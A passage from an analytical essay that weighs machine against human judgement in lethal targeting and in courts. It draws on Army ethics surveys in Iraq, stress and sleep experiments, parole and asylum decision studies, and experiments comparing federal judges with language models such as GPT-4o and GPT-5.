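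If humans make wrongful attacks in 8% of 1,000 engagements and machines do so in 5% of 2,000, the machines are safer per engagement but make 100 wrongful attacks, 20 more than the humans. At these rates, the machines make more wrongful attacks than the humans once they fight more than 1,600 engagements.

A defender of the machines could point to the last column. To make 1,900 correct engagements, soldiers would have needed about 2,065 attempts and would have got about 165 of them wrong. If the army was going to fight all those engagements anyway, the machines have prevented about 65 wrongful attacks. If it fought the extra ones only because machines made attacking quick and cheap, they have added 20 wrongful attacks. So to tell which policy is better, we need to know not just the error rates but also what the army would have done without the machines and how many people each wrongful attack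 harmed.

There are two reasons to expect more attacks. Schwarz and Renic cite reporting that a person using Project Maven, an American targeting system, could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. Heller argues that voters in democracies dislike losing their own soldiers, and research suggests they also dislike killing foreign civilians, so weapons that reduce both would make it easier for their governments to go to war. Heller calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons.

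He replies that most weapons of the past century have also made it easier for leaders to start wars, and that it seems wrong to expose soldiers to avoidable danger to discourage those leaders. These are fair reasons not to single out autonomous weapons for blame. But someone who judges weapons by their consequences still has to count the deaths in the additional wars.

The same arithmetic applies outside war. If a risk score made bail decisions more accurate but also so easy that courts began to consider detention for minor offences, more people could be wrongly jailed.

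### One error in every copy

In Heller's article, an autonomous weapon mistakes a police uniform for a military one and kills a group of policemen. He uses the case to discuss who would be responsible, but it also shows how machine errors can differ from human ones. If a recruit confuses the uniforms, the soldier in the next town may still tell them apart, whereas a fault in the software is liable to make every weapon running it repeat the mistake wherever it is used near police, possibly before anyone has noticed the first one.

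An average error rate does not show this. If each error in the 2,000 invented machine engagements is independent of the others, a 5% rate will produce close to 100 errors. The standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 10, so a total above 130 would be very unlikely. If instead there is a 5% chance that the software contains a flaw that makes every engagement wrongful, and otherwise it makes no errors, the expected number of wrongful engagements is still 100, but the real number will be either 0 or 2,000. Actual systems would fall between these extremes.

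Heller asks whether the kind of error matters to the civilian it kills. It doesn't, but it should matter to whoever approves the weapon, because an army can notice and respond to mistakes that happen a few at a time, whereas a flaw shared by many weapons might lead them to kill a city's entire police force in an afternoon.

Tests may also miss a shared flaw because, as Bo points out, an accuracy rate comes from a sample of cases. If the sample contained no policemen, the confusion over uniforms would not affect the measured rate. Bo also describes targeting systems that treat regular changes of phone number, combined with other indicators, as a sign that someone is a combatant. If some civilians in a war zone have the same habits for innocent reasons, the system will tend to misjudge all of them in the same way.

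Critics say that removing soldiers does not remove human bias, because biased people write the software. One of Heller's better arguments is the reply that programmers and the officers who activate the weapons make their choices before the battle, when they are rested and have time to think, so they will make fewer mistakes than someone under fire. That is probably true, but a programmer's mistake can affect thousands of engagements, while a frightened soldier's usually affects one.

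Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every copy, which nobody can do with soldiers. A false intelligence report or a common prejudice can also lead a whole battalion of soldiers to make the same mistake. How much worse the machines' shared errors are depends largely on how quickly the army can detect a fault and stop using the weapon.

### What the reply would prove

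Suppose that, as Arkin and Heller hope, machines on some kind of mission harm fewer people in total than soldiers do, even soldiers advised by good software, and that the machines' failures do not come in catastrophic clusters. The capacity claim, that machines cannot judge well enough, would then be false for that kind of mission. People who opposed the weapons only because they expected more civilian deaths should change their minds.

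Other critics would object even to machines that outperformed humans. Christof Heyns, formerly the United Nations' investigator on unlawful killings, argues that the rights to life and dignity would forbid full autonomy in the use of force even if autonomous weapons clearly surpassed human targeting and could save many lives (Heyns 2017). Heller relies on Heyns's 2013 UN report to count him among the critics who would accept a machine that complied with the law as well as soldiers do, but the 2017 article rejects that position.

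The comparative reply refutes Heyns only if outcomes are all that matter, which many people do not believe about other decisions. Suppose a judge who took bribes happened to convict fewer innocent people than an honest colleague. We would still think the defendants had been wronged, even those who got the right verdict. A consequentialist can say that bribery does harm by destroying trust in courts, but most people would object even if nobody ever found out about the bribes.

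Heller is openly a consequentialist. He calls the view that machines must not kill people an article of faith, and says that his own position is at least falsifiable. Casualty figures could falsify his forecast about machines, but not his moral premise that outcomes are all that matter, which he has to defend by moral argument. His argument, a powerful one, is that his opponents must be willing to let more civilians die for the sake of their principle.

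He also argues that the principle rules out too much. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range rather than one that somebody has chosen, and few people have called it immoral. Schwarz and Renic reply that the systems that worry them select targets by much broader criteria and with much more autonomy. A critic could also accept the comparison and conclude that some older weapons were worse than we thought, which is as consistent as giving up the principle.

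The reply can more easily persuade someone whose objection is not absolute. Heller quotes *Robots and Respect*, in which Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, accepts that killing fewer noncombatants would establish "a strong consequentialist case" for using the weapons. He also quotes Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argued that machines cannot exercise moral judgement but allow that reducing civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override their objection.

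Their example involves saving 9,000 people. Heller's standard requires only that a machine do at least as well as soldiers, and a machine that just equalled them would save no additional civilians. Matching soldiers is good enough if only outcomes matter, but someone who thinks killing by machine is wrong in itself, though not absolutely forbidden, would need to know how many more lives the machine would save.

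## Evidence on human judgement under stress, fatigue and bias

The comparative reply begins with the claim that the people who now make these decisions often do wrong. In war, the most direct test would be to measure how often soldiers attack the wrong person, but Bo observed that statistics on this are lacking. Researchers have instead asked soldiers about their attitudes and conduct, put volunteers under stress in laboratories, and studied court records.

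### What soldiers in Iraq told the Army

Between August and October 2006, a team of Army mental health specialists surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Their report, the Office of the Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), was the first in its series to cover battlefield ethics. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin reproduces twelve of its findings and concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to follow the laws of war amid the horror of battle.

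Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, published these percentages of respondents who agreed with each statement:

| Statement (paraphrased) | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to get information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
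| I would risk my own safety to help a non-combatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
| I would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

These figures are disturbing but easy to misread. People answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so the 53% of soldiers who did not agree with the first statement may include many who chose the middle. The 55% of soldiers in the last row is also uncertain, because *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44% for the same question in the same survey.

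About 10% of soldiers and Marines also told the team that they had mistreated non-combatants. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) defines mistreatment as damaging Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking someone, when it was not necessary. Most of this seems to have been property damage. In Warner and colleagues' table, 13% of soldiers reported unnecessary damage and 6% hitting or kicking. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) quotes the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, telling reporters that the troops were "not acting on those thoughts", which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who reported mistreating non-combatants.

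These percentages are shares of people, whereas an error rate is a share of decisions. Suppose that 100 soldiers each met civilians 200 times, and ten of the soldiers each hit a civilian once. Then 10% of the soldiers would have mistreated a civilian, but in only 10 of 20,000 encounters, or 0.05%. The survey's 10% is therefore not comparable to a machine's error rate per engagement.

The Army's next survey report, the Office of the Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), acknowledges other weaknesses shared by both surveys. Nobody had validated the ethics questions. The sample was not random and came mainly from front-line companies, so it did not represent all the troops in Iraq. The report also notes that attitudes are only weakly linked to behaviour. Its figures on behaviour come from self-reports, and some soldiers may have kept quiet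 about what they did even in an anonymous survey.

In the 2006 survey, reports of mistreating non-combatants were almost twice as common among soldiers who were very angry, had been through heavy fighting or showed signs of a mental health problem. Some of this difference may reflect opportunity, because soldiers who rarely leave their base rarely meet civilians. In the 2007 survey, the researchers adjusted for hours spent outside the base, and soldiers with mental health problems still reported damaging property about twice as often as others (19.1% against 9.9%).

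When Warner and colleagues also adjusted for combat experiences, combat exposure predicted mistreatment but post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) no longer did. Each extra point on their 45-point exposure scale multiplied the odds of mistreatment by 1.07, so ten extra points roughly doubled them (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). This estimate is imprecise because only 28 soldiers in the analysis had mistreated anyone. Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, also found that PTSD was only weakly linked to unethical conduct (a coefficient of 0.04). Aggression (0.30), witnessing atrocities (0.14) and fighting (0.13) were more strongly linked to it.

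Combat probably makes some people behave worse, though a survey cannot prove it. Aggressive soldiers may get into more fights, but that is unlikely to fully explain the link between combat and bad behaviour, because 45% of the variation in combat experiences in the 2007 survey was between companies, and soldiers do not usually choose their company.

### Stress and lost sleep in the laboratory

Experimenters can assign stress at random, which makes its effects on judgement much easier to identify. In the usual procedure, the Trier Social Stress Test, volunteers give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of unresponsive assessors. They then consider dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five. *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* describes two such experiments in which stressed people were less willing than others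 to harm one person to save several. In one, the researchers separately measured concern for consequences, concern for moral norms and a general preference for inaction. The stressed group paid more attention to norms and had a stronger preference for inaction.

The stressed group's judgement was not obviously worse, because philosophers disagree about whether to push the man off the footbridge. If stress made a soldier more reluctant to kill when a target was doubtful, most civilians would welcome it. But the stress of giving a speech to strangers is a poor substitute for the stress of a gunfight, where fear of death might have the opposite effect.

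Findings on chronic stress also conflict. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2018), in *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*, found that among 197 undergraduates, those under more long-term stress were less willing to break moral rules for a better outcome. Zou, Wu and Liu (2025), in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, registered their plan in advance, then reanalysed data from an earlier study and ran a new one. Neither analysis showed an effect.

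Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled experiments on 14,003 people in which researchers distracted participants, tired out their self-control, encouraged them to think in a particular way or limited their time. On average, these interventions had no statistically significant effect on answers to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. A small effect could still exist, but a large and consistent one would probably have shown up in a sample of that size.

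Cheating is a better test than the footbridge dilemma because most people agree that cheating is wrong. In *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences* (2023), Speer, Martinovici and colleagues stressed volunteers and gave them a task in which they could cheat unnoticed. Stress made relatively dishonest people cheat more and relatively honest people cheat less. If soldiers respond the same way, a unit's average could hide opposite changes in different soldiers.

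Sleep loss is common in war. Soldiers in the 2007 survey averaged 5.6 hours a day, and their officers appeared to underestimate how much this harmed performance. Olsen, Pallesen and Eid tested 71 Norwegian officer cadets when rested and again after five days on about two and a half hours of sleep a night. The cadets ranked considerations relevant to a dilemma, and their "P-score" measured how much weight they gave to general moral principles. When tired, they scored lower and relied more on rules. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* reports a similar but much smaller change among people working at night.

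In the cadet study, the participants who reasoned at the highest level when rested declined the most. Part of that decline may be a statistical effect, because people who score unusually high on one test tend to score closer to average on the next, even if they are rested. A lower P-score also doesn't necessarily mean worse conduct. For example, a tired lieutenant who follows the rule against shooting prisoners is less dangerous to them than one who reasons from first principles.

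More worryingly, tired people may not notice moral issues. *Battlefield ethics training* cites research linking sleep loss to a reduced ability to recognise them. It also cites an experiment by Killgore and colleagues, who kept 26 people awake for 53 hours and found that they decided more slowly but no worse. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* describes a study in which people cheated more after a week of sleeping five or six hours a night, though it found few studies of ethical decisions. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, an experiment with 60 students, napping did not change choices in moral dilemmas.

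Together, these experiments support the comparative reply much less than its advocates might expect. Fatigue may well make soldiers worse at spotting a hidden gun or remembering an order, and so lead to wrongful deaths. But there is little good evidence that stress or fatigue reliably worsens people's moral judgements once they understand the facts.

### Deciding to shoot in under a second

The first-person shooter task shows participants a picture of a man holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, and they must quickly press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Every trial has a right answer, unlike the footbridge dilemma. The experimenters decide which men hold guns, so they can isolate the effect of the men's race.

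*How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* reports that the form of racial bias depends on how long participants have to decide. When they have 630 milliseconds, they shoot more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. When they have 850 milliseconds, the bias appears mostly in their speed, as they are quicker to shoot armed Black men and slower to spare unarmed ones.

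*Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* reports a version of the task with Arab and white targets and about 440 participants, some of them police officers. People made fewer errors when an armed man was Arab than when he was white (effect size 0.23) and responded faster (0.34). These effect sizes are the average difference divided by how much the difference varied from person to person. If that variation follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.23 means that about 59% of people showed the bias in their errors, and the rest showed none or the reverse.

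Studies disagree about which mistakes the bias produces. In *Pulling away from the trigger*, participants were no more likely to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men, but they failed to shoot armed white men more often than armed Black men. This is still unequal treatment, but it would kill different people than a tendency to shoot unarmed Black men would. The participants had answered questions about race beforehand, which may have made them more careful.

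*Cardiac afferent activity modulates the expression of racial stereotypes* describes an experiment in which racial bias depended on whether a picture appeared during a heartbeat or between beats (η² = 0.16, p = 0.027). The experiment had only 30 participants, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

The shooter task is good evidence that race can affect what people think a man is holding. We cannot infer from it how often this happens on the street, where officers see people move and speak and may fear for their lives.

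### Parole before and after lunch

The best-known evidence that fatigue affects judges comes from Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 parole-board rulings by eight judges on 50 days over ten months. Judges ruled for about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session, nearly none by the end, and about 65% again after a break for food. The researchers suggested that making many decisions wears judges down, so they increasingly choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

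This result is less alarming because the order of the cases was not entirely random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed people who worked in the system and found that the board tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those without lawyers won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers.

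Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account. A rough calculation also suggests that lawyers cannot explain all of it. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and no prisoner at the end did, the average approval rates for the two groups would predict a fall from 35% to 15%, rather than the observed fall from 65% to almost nothing.

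In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Andreas Glöckner (2016) proposed that scheduling, rather than fatigue, could explain the drop in favourable rulings before lunch. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes, against 5.2 for refusals. A judge who has six minutes left before lunch and expects the next case to be long may sensibly leave it until afterwards. The cases heard just before lunch will then mostly be short ones, which tend to be refusals. In Glöckner's simulation, judges who planned ahead this way produced a drop of similar size, even though hunger did not affect any ruling.

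The simulation means that the figures alone cannot show that the Israeli judges were hungry or tired, though it does not prove that they behaved this way. The parole study is weak evidence for replacing judges with software, although people often cite it as strong evidence. The figures also do not measure who deserved parole. If hunger did change the rulings, the judges may have been too lenient after breakfast, too harsh before lunch, or both.

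### One asylum claim, different judges

Evidence of noise, the unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, is much stronger. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined American asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. No two refugees' cases are identical, so the study compared the judges' overall records. Courts generally assign cases to judges without regard to the merits, so over hundreds of cases, judges in the same court should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims, especially among applicants from one country.

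In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, and another in the same building granted it to 88%. If both had heard the same 100 cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83. If each had heard 100 different cases, chance differences between the cases would typically have shifted a judge's rate by no more than about five percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. This pair is extreme, and two judges picked at random would usually differ by less.

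Comparing averages can also underestimate noise. Two judges who each grant asylum to half of their applicants have the same average, even if each would have refused everyone the other accepted. Researchers can detect such disagreement by giving several judges the same file, as they have done with federal judges and language models.

When two judges disagree about the same claim, at least one must be wrong if the law has a single right answer. The records are not enough to tell which one, or whether the average judge is any better. Noise is therefore evidence of a lot of error, but comparing judges with machines would also require knowing the right answers.

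### Mistakes and differences of value

Someone who shoots a man because his phone looked like a gun has made a factual mistake, and would usually agree. Approval of torture is different, because better eyesight or more sleep might not change it. American rules already prohibited physical contact during questioning, as the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* noted, but many soldiers thought torture should be allowed. Most people would say these soldiers were morally wrong, and there are good arguments for that, but we can't get those arguments from a survey.

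Some of these soldiers may only have been confused. Human Rights First blamed senior officials for equivocating about what counted as torture. If that explanation is right, the survey partly measured the effects of bad leadership.

The asylum figures probably also reflect both error and disagreement. Judges may misremember testimony or know little about Colombia. But they may also disagree about how much doubt should defeat a claim, because they differ on whether it is worse to send a refugee back to danger or to admit someone who is lying. Software would apply the same standard to every applicant. This would be fairer in one respect, since the outcome would no longer depend on which judge was available, but someone would still have to choose the standard, and applying it consistently would not make it right.

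### What rest, training and panels can change

Heller argues that human judgement is hard to free from bias even in the best conditions and "almost impossible to debias" in combat. The training that Warner and colleagues evaluated is some evidence against this, at least for conduct. Seven to eight months into a fifteen-month deployment in Iraq, officers and sergeants led their own soldiers through a 60-to-90-minute discussion using film clips, including one from *Black Hawk Down* about deciding whether a child is an enemy combatant. The training dealt mainly with everyday treatment of civilians, because existing material often focused on hard dilemmas, such as whether to shoot a child who might give away a secret mission.

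The researchers compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

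The fall in hitting and kicking was not statistically significant, but the other changes were. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers whose commanders had just told them how to behave may have learned to give better answers rather than to act better. But the second group had seen more combat in several respects, which should have made its answers worse. Heller is mostly concerned with biases that distort quick decisions under fire, which the study did not test. Even so, ninety minutes of discussion may have done some good in the middle of a war, so an army should try it before concluding that its soldiers cannot improve.

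Better tactics and training may also improve decisions to shoot. An extra 220 milliseconds seems to replace some wrongful shootings with slower responses, so tactics that give officers more time could help. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* reviews 15 eye-tracking studies and finds that accurate officers look efficiently at what matters, such as the suspect's hands. Trainers could teach that habit, although the link alone does not prove that teaching it would prevent mistakes.

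Courts have more options because they have more time. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) reports that the expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17% to 11% after Congress introduced federal sentencing guidelines in the 1980s. Guidelines reduce this disparity by making judges ignore some differences between defendants, and if moral judgement cannot be codified, some of those differences will matter.

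Panels can reduce error without such rules. If three judges decide independently and each is right in 80% of cases, a majority vote will be right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. But this improvement depends on the judges making different mistakes, so a vote will not correct a prejudice they all share. Panels also take time to convene, so they cannot help a soldier under fire.

Some failures come more from faulty information or poor coordination than from tired or biased individuals. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes two. In 1994 American fighter pilots mistook two American helicopters over Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar plane had given the helicopters permission to be there, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors. In 1999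 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, partly because of faulty maps. Planners usually have days or weeks to check a fixed target of that kind, but the reviewers still missed the mistake. An autonomous weapon given the same coordinates would have hit the same building.

### Judging badly and being unable to judge

A soldier who kicks a civilian in a rage has judged badly or ignored his own judgement, but this doesn't show that he cannot tell right from wrong. He may later recognise that he did wrong. In the 2006 survey, 28% of soldiers and 31% of Marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. Arkin rightly lists this as a failing, but people who know they are stuck have noticed a moral question and can ask someone for help.

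Sleep loss may come closer to removing the capacity for moral judgement, if exhausted people really do stop noticing moral issues, because they cannot weigh what they have not noticed. This loss is usually temporary, though, and an officer who knows about it can send a tired soldier to bed or give the decision to someone who has slept.

A person shot by mistake suffers the same harm whether the soldier judged badly or could not judge at all. The difference matters more to anyone deciding what to do next, because people who are able to judge can often see what went wrong and apply the lesson to similar cases. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than exhausted soldiers or inconsistent judges may be the better choice, but human mistakes are not evidence that a machine will make fewer, or that it can judge at all.

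## Experiments giving judges and language models the same cases

To compare people and machines fairly, researchers have to give both the same cases. Judges rarely agree to take part in experiments, but two groups of American federal judges did. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, later gave those judges' cases to language models.

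Legal scholars distinguish formalism, which means deciding cases by legal rules alone, from realism, which means letting justice, policy or sympathy affect the result. Many scholars think judges are realists in practice but write their opinions as if they were formalists.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn adapted a real case from the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding and abetting war crimes because he had supported the forces that committed them. The main issue on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Each of 31 federal judges had up to an hour to decide whether to uphold or reverse the conviction.

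The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier tribunal ruling that no such proof was necessary, which supported the conviction, and the others received a ruling that it was necessary. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The experimenters treated the difference between the defendants as legally irrelevant to the appeal.

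Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 students. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. These percentages of decisions upholding the conviction follow from the differences between groups that they report:

| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction, Horvat | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Precedent supports conviction, Vuković | 100% | 92% | 96% |
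| Precedent supports reversal, Horvat | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Precedent supports reversal, Vuković | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The students and the model responded to the precedent and hardly at all to the defendant. The judges did the opposite, although law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges upheld more convictions when the precedent supported reversal, but this may be due to chance, since there were only 31 judges across four versions.

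None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three gave reasons for upholding the conviction but voted to reverse it, and the table uses their corrected votes. None of GPT-4o's responses had this mismatch.

The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who found it badly argued could lawfully reject it. But that does not explain why judges treated Horvat and Vuković differently. A judge might have taken Horvat's remorse as a sign that he had lacked criminal intent, but nobody gave that reason.

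### Prompting the model to judge like a professional

Posner and Saran tried six ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 judges, it predicted 18 votes to uphold in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so its forecast barely depended on the precedent or the defendant. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it described Horvat's later work as notable in its explanations but did not count that work in his favour.

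Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, Lon Fuller's thought experiment about trapped cavers who kill and eat a companion. Five fictional judges disagree about whether the survivors are guilty. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when they told it to adopt each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When told to reason as a legal realist, it gave moral and policy arguments for the rule it was already applying. The model could describe how a realist might depart from the law, but these instructions did not make it do so.

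Asking the model to imagine being a subject in a social science experiment made little difference. Posner and Saran count one prompt as a partial success: when they asked the model to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, its answers varied with the defendant. But they report that it agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the reverse of what the judges did.

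Fourteen further tests used newer models or different settings, and in twelve of them the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some newer models responded to sympathy, though not all in the same direction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathy cues because the documents exceeded its input limit and it had to work from summaries of the longest ones. But they report that the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which the model received in full.

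Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o probably judged worse than the professionals, because it judged like students and few people would want students as judges. This argument is weak, because students may know less about running a trial or questioning a witness but still handle one point of law better than judges who let a defendant's manner sway them. Some newer models are also closer to the students than to the judges but still far from the students. Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the judges by about 60 percentage points on average and from the students by 33.

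### A road accident in Kansas

The second experiment used an everyday dispute because war-crimes appeals are rare. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a crash. Beatrice Parker was severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving, and a court had valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped it at $250,000.

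In one version, the crash happened in Kansas, both friends lived in Nebraska at the time, and the case came before a court in South Dakota, where Rodgers had since moved. South Dakota uses a standard, an open-ended test that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took that state to be Nebraska, because both friends had lived there, so the "correct" answer was to apply Nebraska law and award Parker $750,000.

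If Rodgers had moved to Wyoming instead, the correct answer for the same crash would have been different, because Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Kansas law would have applied, and Parker would have received $250,000.

The experimenters also made one of the friends more likeable, through details such as being a paramedic rather than a drug dealer, but this did not change the correct answer. If Rodgers was the likeable one in the South Dakota case, sympathy favoured Kansas law and its cap, but the correct choice was still Nebraska law. The two courts, two accident locations and two choices of likeable friend made eight versions of the case.

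The judges gave the correct answer 52% of the time. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran GPT-5 25 times on each version, and it was correct all 200 times. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5. The other models varied widely:

| Model | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
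| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule. It apparently chose the law of the friends' home state regardless of what the court's own law required, which produced a score similar to guessing.

### Were the judges wrong?

The judges' 52% looks less like guesswork when we separate those who had the Wyoming rule from those who had the South Dakota standard. Only 13 of the 61 judges had the Wyoming rule, and ten of them followed it. Two of the other three invoked a public policy exception to avoid the cap. The other 26 of the 29 "errors" came under the South Dakota standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that this standard has only one correct answer.

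Under the standard, judges should consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. The materials also allow a court to consider which state has the better law. One judge thought the rental car, the crash and Parker's treatment, all in Kansas, outweighed the shared home in Nebraska. A judge who reasons this way may be using discretion the law provides.

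Discretion does not excuse every departure from the law. Fourteen of the 26 judges said that the friends lived in different states, usually because Rodgers had moved after the crash. This is an ordinary legal mistake, because the standard concerns where the friends lived at the time of the crash. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of the 21 wrong rulings it gave when both friends had lived in Kansas, but GPT-5 did not.

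The experiment also cannot show whether judges follow rules more closely than standards, because the two states' laws differ in content as well as form. Wyoming's rule favours the place of the accident, while South Dakota's standard favours the shared home. A judge who believes that the place of the accident should always decide would appear to follow the law in Wyoming and ignore it in South Dakota. Separating the two explanations would require testing other combinations, such as a strict rule that favours the shared home.

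Some judges may have deliberately departed from the law because they thought the cap unjust. The law required the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (2021), an earlier draft by Klerman and Spamann, reported that many judges chose full compensation where the law seemed to forbid it. The pattern is not statistically significant and could be chance, but fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, including the Kansas court in 2019, shortly after this experiment.

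### Scoring justice as error

Scoring decisions by whether they follow the law assumes the formalist view that good judging means applying the law correctly. A judge who knowingly departs from the law to give an injured woman full compensation gets the same score as one who makes a legal error because they misread her address.

If we scored the same decisions by how often Parker received full compensation, the judges would do better than GPT-5, with 69% against 50%, though a few points of that gap arise because the judges saw slightly more cases in which the law favoured her. A realist might prefer this measure, but it isn't neutral either, because it counts every use of the cap as a failure.

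Some departures from formal law are easier to defend than others. A judge who thinks that a disfigured woman deserves full compensation has a reason that applies to any victim, whether or not the judge likes her. Two of the Wyoming judges put a version of this reason in writing. Favouring Horvat on a point of law because he later seemed a better man is much harder to justify, and none of the judges who may have done so admitted it.

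Posner thinks models are formalists partly because they learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which leave out judges' real motives (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture he gave in April 2026). He regards this as a limitation, because judges sometimes soften rules that would otherwise produce bad outcomes. But a model may be better for not having learned motives that judges would be embarrassed to publish.

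GPT-5's perfect score therefore shows great legal accuracy, which is valuable when the law is just, but it provides little evidence about moral judgement. The moral question of whether to limit Parker's compensation arose when Kansas adopted the cap, and a formalist judge, human or machine, accepts the state's answer. Judges have good democratic reasons to do this, since voters can remove legislators who pass bad laws. But if no list of rules can capture morality, some of those answers will be wrong in particular cases, and someone needs to be able to recognise when they are.

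### Consistent sentences and consistent mistakes

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) tests models on sentencing, where the law usually leaves more room for judgement. It compares sentences from 123 retired judges with those from GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', so using them would reduce noise in sentencing.

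The study also concludes that models can give "more accurate sentencing decisions than human judges", but this does not follow. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the study treats the judges' average as correct and finds that the models came closer to it than the judges did. Judges who disagree must be some distance from their average, while a model that always gives a middling sentence will be close to it.

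Suppose three judges choose sentences of 3, 5 and 7 years and a model always chooses 6. The judges' average is 5 years. The individual judges differ from that by about 1.3 years on average, and the model differs by 1. If the right sentence is 4 years, the judges miss it by about 1.7 years on average and the model by 2, so the model is closer to the judges' average but further from the right answer. Using the average as the standard would also hide any mistake that most judges share.

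Language models acting as jurors also varied less than people in their estimates of guilt. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, gave an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial to GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared 2,304 responses with those of human mock jurors in an earlier experiment. The standard deviation of the models' estimates ranged from 3 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, while that of people's estimates ranged from 22 to 32.

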